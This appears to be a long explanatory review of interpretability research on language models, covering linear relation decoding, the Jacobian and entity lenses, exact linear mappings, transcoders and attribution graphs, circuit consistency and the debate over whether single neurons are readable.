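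Agreement on answers could still be a coincidence of geometry, so Hernandez and colleagues ran the formula backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and for Cat Stevens it predicts "guitar". If o and o′ are the two outputs, the formula implies that adding

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" should turn the trumpet into a guitar, and it does. (They used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in W, because the weak ones mostly amplify noise.) Such edits succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average. That is good evidence of mechanistic fidelity, more than a probe (a separate readout trained on hidden states) can provide by itself. It is also a best case, since they chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make the edits work. And an edit only has to push the output far enough in the right direction,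 which may be why edits succeeded more often than the formula's own predictions.

The same formula can recover a fact that the model's answer contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice state a falsehood, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J nearly always repeated the falsehood, and its top prediction was true for 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the formula to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, its top prediction was true 54 per cent of the time. When the formula is right and the output is wrong, the disagreement shows that the hidden state still carried the correct fact.

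### Capitals and fathers

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the main test on the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 28 relations whose subjects are named things such as people, countries and companies. They compared the formula's output with Olmo's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The two matched 87.5 per cent of the time for capitals and 7.5 per cent of the time for people's fathers.

The figure for capitals is less reliable than it looks. The 87.5 per cent is 21 of 24 countries, and 16 of the 24 had already served as examples in the prompt or as reference subjects. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored. They ran a harder test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Olmo names all 22 capitals correctly, but the formula, with β fixed at 3, got 12 right. It gave "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and "Geneva" for Switzerland.

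Such faults are far too small to explain the gap between capitals and fathers. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the gap comes mostly from the subject's hidden state, rather than from some relations being more linear than others, and that one can predict how well the formula will work without using the relation.

Their method adapts the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built to list the words that a hidden state makes a model likely to produce. An older tool, the logit lens, scores every token as if a middle-layer hidden state were already the final one. This gives gibberish in earlier layers, which do not represent things in the same way as the last. The Jacobian lens first translates the hidden state by multiplying it by an average Jacobian:

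J(ℓ) = average of the Jacobians from the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t to the final hidden state at position t′

The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onward. A single prompt's Jacobian reflects both what the model is generally disposed to output and what it is doing in that prompt, and averaging is meant to keep only the general disposition. The lens can list words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, as it did with "halfway" and "done" while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five. It can list only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

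However, a word's appearance in the lens is weak evidence about how the model retrieves a fact. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active among these representations, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But Claude still recalled simple facts when the researchers blocked these representations entirely.

The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues takes its Jacobians from things of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for", with the name in place of the braces. It then scores all tokens using

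average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

This is the subject-dependent part of the earlier formula, without the anchor and with Jacobians from a prompt that mentions no relation. The subtraction removes what the subject shares with the reference subjects, which can include useful information. For a set of French speakers, the typical rank of the token "French" worsened from 47 to 665 when the reference subjects were also French speakers. A second version of the lens therefore omits the subtraction.

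For each subject, Rohweder and colleagues recorded how high the entity lens ranked Olmo's answer about the relation. Across the 28 relations, the typical rank and the linear formula's fidelity correlated at 0.74. The table shows some of these relations. Its last column converts the published scores, which are logarithms, back into ranks, with 1 as the top.

| Relation | Formula agrees with Olmo | Subjects per answer | Typical rank of Olmo's answer |
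|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 95% | 63.6 | 17 |
| Landmark's continent | 92% | 189.4 | 270 |
| Country's capital | 87.5% | 1.0 | 7 |
| Person's occupation | 71% | 26.5 | 550 |
| Person's university | 59% | 1.3 | 24,000 |
| Country's currency | 40% | 1.3 | 31,000 |
| Person's father | 7.5% | 1.0 | 5,100 |
| Company's chief executive | 5% | 1.0 | 32,000 |

The correlation held after controls for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens, and when each type of subject was left out in turn. The result was weaker on other models. Across seven models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74, with Olmo the highest, and on one Qwen model the plain logit lens predicted fidelity better (0.79 against 0.66). The correlation also depends on the exact text of the neutral prompt. On that Qwen model it was 0.34 until a line break was added before the prompt.

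"Paris" seems to be readily available in the hidden state of "France" before anyone asks about capitals, while the father's name is seldom readily available in a person's hidden state. Rohweder and colleagues call this salience. To check this, they had Olmo write freely about each subject. Answers that appeared often in this text were also more likely to rank near the top of the lens's output.

### What the two parts of the formula carry

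An experiment on the 22 countries supports this account more directly than the correlation does. Rohweder and colleagues kept the anchor from the capital formula but replaced the subject-dependent part, Ws, with the one from the largest-city formula. The hybrid still gave 12 capitals, while the anchor alone gave none. The anchor appears to determine which question is answered, and Ws appears to supply information about the country that is useful for either question. The father and mother relations would have been the strictest test, since they share 748 subjects and have answers of the same kind, but their formulas almost never gave the right name, so they could not be used.

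Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, had reached a similar view with a different method. They trained their linear maps on known facts instead of averaging Jacobians, and scored them against the true answers, so what they call faithfulness is closer to truth. They then applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The map for the gender people associate with an occupation also worked for university degrees and personality traits, with a score of about 0.65 in every combination. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than one specific relation. This would explain "Geneva", which is a prominent Swiss city but not the capital, because a formula labelled "capital of" may be closer to "city associated with this country".

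Shared properties also create a lot of duplication among the maps. The 47 maps for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a joint version that has under a million and scored higher than formulas built from Jacobians. The joint version did less well on new cases. On a larger set of 79 relations, it gave the right answer for 42 per cent of the subjects it had not trained on, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing the relation's most common answer. Except in arithmetic, it could produce a working map for a new relation only if its training set contained a near-equivalent. Given maps for some arithmetic operations, such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it produced maps for others that were right 96 per cent of the time.

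### Faults in the test questions

Most of this evidence comes from one collection of facts that Hernandez and colleagues assembled. Rohweder and colleagues found several problems with it.

Scoring uses only the first token of each answer. Olmo's answer to where a person studied begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so the formula can agree with Olmo without identifying any university. The relation therefore reaches 59 per cent in the table even though the typical rank in the lens is about 24,000. Among mothers' names, 61 per cent share a first token with another name on the list.

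The error was worse for two relations about US presidents, their birth year and election year. Olmo's tokenizer splits a year into a space followed by digits, so the formula matched the model every time just by predicting the space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores from 100 per cent to 74 and 79 per cent. Leaving the error in these two of the 28 relations would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

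Other failures occur because the model associates the name with something else. The data set lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token in the lens was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens showed "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also refers to computerised machine tools. If the formula gives a wrong occupation for Thommessen, that is little evidence about whether occupations are linear, because the error arose earlier, when the model identified whom the name refers to.

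### Answers about subjects that do not exist

The linear formula βWs + b gives an answer for every possible s, whether or not the model has ever come across the subject, so it gives one for an invented name just as it does for France. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suspected that language models have the same weakness.

They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a building called Tedoso Hall and a company called Dalete Systems, and asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about them. The right response is to decline, so they counted any definite answer as a hallucination. They measured how linear each relation was by fitting a linear map to three quarters of the real facts and checking how much it improved the match in direction between subject and object on the rest. The models hallucinated more often on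 more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

This does not establish that the linear mechanism causes the invention, because relations with few possible answers tend to score as linear and are also easy to guess at. "United States" is a sensible guess for the location of any hall, but naming the head of Dalete Systems requires inventing a person. The association remained after Lu and colleagues adjusted for how concentrated the answers are, though they accept that their adjustments do not fully separate the two explanations.

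Their results on real subjects complicate the use of linearity as a sign of reliable knowledge. On the more linear relations, the models were right more often when they answered. But the models' wrong answers were also more often of the right kind, such as a real company or country, and readers are less likely to notice such errors.

### An exact matrix for one input

All of these formulas are approximate. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives a linear formula that reproduces a model's output to about one part in a million. The revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reduces the error to below one part in ten trillion by computing with more digits.

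The method relies on the fact that each operation in many open models has the form A(x)·x, some multiplier that depends on the input, times the input. Attention multiplies the tokens' values by scores, and the scores themselves depend on the tokens. Rescaling divides a hidden state by a measure of its own size. The feed-forward networks use gates, which let a number through at a strength that depends on the input. Golden runs the model once on a prompt and records every score, divisor and gate. He then holds them all fixed at the recorded values, and what is left is only multiplication by constants and addition. The whole model collapses into one matrix per token:

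output = M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + … + Mₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that the program looks up for token i. The calculation takes about ten seconds for an eight-token prompt on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, does not reproduce the output.

The matrices may explain the model poorly despite this accuracy, as a single gate shows. One of the gates these models use is f(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881. Freezing it there turns the function into 0.881x, which gives exactly the right value at 2 but has a slope of 0.881. The true slope at 2 is 1.09, because raising x also raises the sigmoid. The table compares the frozen version with the tangent, the line that a first-order approximation would use.

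| x | True value | Frozen at x = 2 | Tangent at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.881 | −1.511 |

At x = 2.1 the frozen version's error is more than 90 times the tangent's. At x = −1 both are badly wrong. The frozen coefficient correctly divides up the output already produced, but it does not give the effect of even a small change in the input. The perfect match at x = 2 follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the coefficient predicts such effects. Any function of the form A(x)·x would show the same match, and so would a language model with random weights.

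Golden acknowledges this limit, writing that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. He thinks it matters less for language models, because their inputs are always whole tokens and nobody needs to know what happens in between. This addresses the worry about tiny changes, but people who want an explanation usually ask what a different word would have done, and that is a large change. Attribution graphs also hold attention scores fixed, so conclusions drawn from them about other inputs are limited in the same way.

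The matrices contain some readable material. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". When Golden computed a matrix from "The Golden Gate" and mixed it into a model's processing of "Here is a painting of the", the model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. He counts this as validation. It shows that the matrix can push other text towards the bridge, but he reports only three such trials, and none of them tests whether the matrix explains the prompt it came from.

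In the clinic example, Golden's method would reproduce the scores behind "wait" for the 34-year-old almost perfectly. But changing "34" to "64" would change the attention scores and the gates, and therefore every matrix in the formula. The doctor would still have to run the model again to find out whether age made the difference.

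## Tracing the steps behind one output

Golden's matrices map the words of a message to the answer in a single multiplication, so they contain no intermediate steps. An attribution graph is an attempt to recover those steps for one prompt. Its nodes stand for concepts, and its arrows show how much each concept contributed to the next. In the clinic, such a graph might show that the language model went from "chest pain" and "sweating" to "possible heart attack" and then to "urgent", or that it reached "urgent" by another route.

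### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The natural unit for such a graph is the neuron. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP in papers on this subject, consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from a token's hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state. If every neuron responded to just one concept, an analyst could follow the computation by looking at which neurons were active.

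Many neurons did not seem to work that way. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated patterns. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other findings that turned researchers away from neurons. A model's representation of a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

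A common remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of new units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, but they are awkward for tracing steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a great many neurons, and each neuron responds to its input along its own curve. Following one feature to the next requires accounting for all of those curves. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input, so its features can take the place of the neurons.

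### The cross-layer transcoder

The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the hidden state that the feed-forward network at layer ℓ reads, and m(ℓ) its output. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

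features(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

Each row of the table E(ℓ) belongs to one feature. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The decoder then estimates the output by adding up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

m̂(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · features(1) + D(2→ℓ) · features(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · features(ℓ)

Training adjusts the tables E and D to minimise

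sum over layers of ‖m̂(ℓ) − m(ℓ)‖² + λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · activationᵢ)

The first term measures how far the estimate is from the real output. The second penalizes active features, with weight λ. Because tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so training mainly reduces the number of active features. The factor ‖Dᵢ‖, the overall size of feature i's decoder entries, prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder to compensate.

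Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, had an error of 21.7 per cent. Training transcoders takes a lot of computing power. The team estimates that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

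People still have to name the features, usually by reading passages in which each one is active. Addition allows a rare check on the names, because an analyst can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature responds. Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in their own names. For example, they had named one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

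### From the transcoder to a graph

Replacing all the neurons with the features gives a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a test set. Ameisen and colleagues restricted that set to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. The two models disagree partly because small errors at each layer add up.

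A replacement that fails half the time on such tokens is a poor guide to any particular answer. For a single prompt, therefore, they build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its internal values, then fix the attention scores and the divisors used in rescaling at the recorded values. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's estimate:

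m̂(ℓ) + [m(ℓ) − m̂(ℓ)] = m(ℓ)

The local replacement model now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. As with Golden's matrices, the algebra guarantees this match whatever m̂ is, so the match is not evidence that the features mirror the model's own steps. Even a transcoder with no error on its training texts could have learned a different mechanism that gives the same results on those texts.

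The attribution graph is a record of what happens inside the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the scores of the likeliest next tokens. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the arrow from a source s to a target t has the size

edge(s→t) = activation of s × weight(s→t)

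The weight of the arrow from feature s to feature t is how much t's input rises for each unit of s. It is the sum over all direct routes from s to t, within one token's hidden state and from token to token through the fixed attention. Routes through a third feature appear in the graph as separate arrows. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

### A small graph with numbers

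Suppose the clinic's language model answers "urgent" to a message that mentions chest pain and sweating, and the graph has only three features. The values are invented.

| From | To | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chest pain" | "possible heart attack" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "sweating" | "possible heart attack" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error term, early layer | "possible heart attack" | – | – | 0.8 |
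| "possible heart attack" | score of "urgent" | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "chest pain" | score of "urgent" | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Error term, late layer | score of "urgent" | – | – | 1.0 |

The input to "possible heart attack" is 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.0, which is above its threshold of 3, so it is active at 4.0. The score of "urgent" is 2.4 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 4.0. The "chest pain" and "sweating" features get all their input from the patient's words.

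Two measures describe how much of this the features account for. Both first express each arrow as a share of its target's total input, using absolute values so arrows that lower a score also count. Here, 60 per cent of the score comes from "possible heart attack", 15 per cent directly from "chest pain" and 25 per cent from an error term. "Possible heart attack" gets 50 per cent of its input from "chest pain", 30 per cent from "sweating" and 20 per cent from an error term.

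The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. In this graph it is 0.15 + 0.60 × (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.63. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from error terms and averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output:

completeness = (1 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.18 × 1) ÷ (1 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.18) ≈ 0.83

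The four terms stand for the score of "urgent" and the features "possible heart attack", "chest pain" and "sweating". "Sweating" has the least influence of the three, at 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, so pruning would remove it first. Whatever "sweating" contributed then counts as error, and the pruned graph's replacement score falls to 0.45.

But removing "sweating" from the computation, not just from the drawing, has a large effect. The input to "possible heart attack" drops to 2.8, below the threshold of 3, so that feature switches off and the score of "urgent" falls from 4.0 to 1.6. Multiplying along the arrows gives an expected drop of only 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. Like the frozen coefficients in Golden's method, the arrows divide up an activation that has already occurred, so they can badly underestimate the effect of removing one of its causes.

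Full graphs are much larger and can have up to millions of arrows, even for short prompts. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows, and the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented security group, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. With the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and with a stricter setting it had 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

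Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that activate when a prompt is about arithmetic. The published scores therefore apply to the underlying graphs, which are far harder to read.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation on this prompt to find out which it did.

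The researchers sorted the features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another leads from "capital" to "say a capital" and joins the first at "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer that bypasses "Texas", so the two-step route and the memorised association operate in parallel.

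With the labels and groups already fixed, they next intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In a more telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the middle step. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" strongly enough to change the answer, which became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model looks up the capital of whichever state is active in the middle step, because damage to almost any important component can spoil an answer, but this change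 produced the specific new answer that the graph predicts. When the replacement was not an American state, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly, and they suggest that such places fit less naturally into this mechanism.

Each step in this graph is also true of the world, but the method doesn't check that. If the model had learned to place Dallas in Oklahoma, that intermediate step would be false, but the graph could have been just as clear and the interventions just as successful.

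### How well the graphs predict interventions

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. This figure is a rough estimate of how often the researchers found something they considered worth reporting and does not measure accuracy.

The scores vary with the type of transcoder. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers, which shortens the paths and leaves fewer places where an error term can interrupt them.

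Shorter paths can also omit real steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders contained a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into a few early features. If the original model contains the chain, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it, though easier to read.

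For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the interventions hold attention fixed, as the graph does, and are therefore almost certain to confirm a direct arrow from one feature to the next. A stronger test is whether the effect passes on to a third feature and to the answer.

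They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This is the most direct evidence on the mechanistic fidelity of the method as a whole, and it supports using the method only for short chains of steps.

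The tests in the successful case studies are easier to pass. The researchers change whole groups of features at once, check whether the effects go in the right direction, and usually apply the change at whichever layer gives the largest effect. Switching a feature off often has too little effect to change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should make the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Both results fit the account of two separate paths, but the more detailed explanation of the digits fit only the first.

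### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph with fixed attention can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it, which is often the interesting part. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph contains an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction and almost nothing else. Simpler models are known to solve such prompts by finding an earlier "Aunt" and attending to the word after it. The graph would not show such a search, because it takes place in the attention scores, which the graph treats as given.

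The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model chose option B because of features active just after the letter B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that mark correct options, but they could not fully explain how these direct the model's attention.

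The graphs also omit inactive features, which can be needed to explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, an analyst needs to know why the features for declining were inactive. The researchers found those features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

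Error terms can also outnumber the other nodes. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse. The transcoder had seen little text like that in training. Someone auditing a model is likely to care about such unusual inputs.

### From one prompt to the next

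*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model takes the same steps on similar prompts, using a standard exercise. The model should complete "Kelly and Jack went to the shop. Jack gave a drink to" with "Kelly". The study used 3,000 such prompts, built from 15 different wordings, with the two names in either order at the start.

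Their method, ACC++, explains the attention scores instead of freezing them, and needs no transcoder. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own way of comparing queries and keys. ACC++ traces a prompt as follows:

1. Find the components that contribute directly to the score of the correct name.
2. For each attention head among them, split what earlier components wrote into the hidden state into separate signals, along directions derived from that head's query and key tables.
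3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the head's attention to the relevant token.
4. Remove the signals, largest first, until the attention falls below a set level. Record the removed signals as its cause.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that produced those signals.

None of the three models Franco and colleagues tested had a single circuit for the task. A circuit is the set of components responsible for a behaviour. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the circuits fell into two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. Gemma 2 2B showed weaker grouping of both kinds. Franco and colleagues therefore propose using the most typical circuit of each family as the unit of explanation.

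The study traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, and the largest model had about 2 billion parameters. Within those limits, the result undermines averaging over many prompts and presenting the average as the model's method. In GPT-2 Small, an average would mix two mechanisms and might not describe either of them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied a broader range of tasks. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the top 10 per cent of units by estimated importance. The units were either single neurons or large components (attention heads and entire feed-forward networks). For each task, they also formed a shared circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of that task's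 circuits.

Consistency is the fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to its task's shared circuit. Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its shared circuit is switched off, minus the average loss from switching off the other tasks' circuits. The table gives both measures for two ways of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units and method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
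|---|---|---|
| Large components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Large components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The large components recur from example to example, but they appear to be general-purpose, since switching off the circuit for addition harms performance on the science questions about as much as switching off the circuit for those questions. By contrast, few neurons recur across examples of the same task. A neuron circuit in these models also contains at least 23,000 neurons, too many for a person to read.

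Li and Subramani found sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B only slightly more consistent than neurons. They did not test attribution graphs, so their figures do not apply directly to cases like the Dallas prompt.

The low consistency of neurons has several possible causes. The models may really take different steps on different examples, as Franco and colleagues found. The importance estimates may also be noisy. For large components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. (Other work has found that scores for circuits also change with small details of how researchers switch components off.)

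The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became even narrower as the transcoder grew. The same general step could appear as different features in different graphs, which would make the model's computation look more varied than it is to an analyst comparing them.

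Comparing many graphs is also laborious because people have to interpret each one by hand. Franco and colleagues automated part of this with a system that writes explanations of the signals, and they report reliable explanations for a large fraction of them. Describing the signals automatically is easier than checking whether the account of how they connect is right.

### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, had helped establish the case against neurons as units of analysis. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern models have one main job, and that much of what looks like a mixture of jobs is related offshoots of that main one.

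He reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a pointed, V-shaped outline found in both images. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. These cases matter because almost any two pictures have something in common, so a label invented after seeing both explains little. A label explains more if it also fits new pictures, including ones that should lower the activation.

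For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. A closer comparison is Cammarata's recount of GPT-2 XL, reported in the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The improvement is still large, though it depends on how much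 variety a "main meaning" can include. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose.

Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, avoid part of this dispute by studying what neurons add to the hidden state instead of only what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. In one open Llama model, a neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, does not mention John.

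The qualification "at once" matters because a graph of one prompt only has to show what the neuron contributes on that prompt, and this evidence suggests that the contribution is nearly always a single concept. Predicting what the neuron will do on other prompts still requires knowing everything that activates it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, finds that neurons can be described concisely and their activity predicted, but that some also respond to other concepts. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

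Shone and Dunlap also confirm that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they test neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

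If neurons are readable, they have a clear advantage for tracing because their contributions add up exactly to the feed-forward output. The graph needs no error terms for a transcoder's mistakes, and there is no risk that a transcoder works differently from the original network. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their procedure works with neurons. But in their 2025 comparison, neurons with weak activations removed did worse than transcoder features on every measure. Goodfire's results suggest that the comparison is worth repeating with the newer descriptions.

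Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something different in combination with others. Li and Subramani's results give this objection some support, since neurons were the units that varied most from one example to the next. Readable neurons would also leave the attention scores unexplained. In the clinic, an analyst might find a neuron for heart attacks and see that it was active, but would still need another method to learn why the model attended to "chest pain" in one patient's message but not in another's.

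## Recovering maps, states and rules from activations and behaviour

Attribution graphs start from one output and work backwards. An analyst can also start from a fact about the world that the language model would need for its task, such as where the pieces stand in a game, and look for it in the hidden states. A simple readout that recovers the fact would meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a local world model.

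### How a probe works

The usual readout is a probe, which an analyst trains while leaving the language model itself unchanged:

1. Run the language model on many inputs for which the true state of the world is known.
2. Record the hidden state x at one layer for each input.
3. Fit a table of weights W so that Wx predicts the true state.
4. Score the predictions on inputs left out of the fitting.

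If the state is a category, such as "black", "white" or "empty", softmax turns Wx into probabilities. If it is a number y, such as a latitude, the fit minimises

sum of (y − Wx)² + λ · (sum of the squared weights)

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples.

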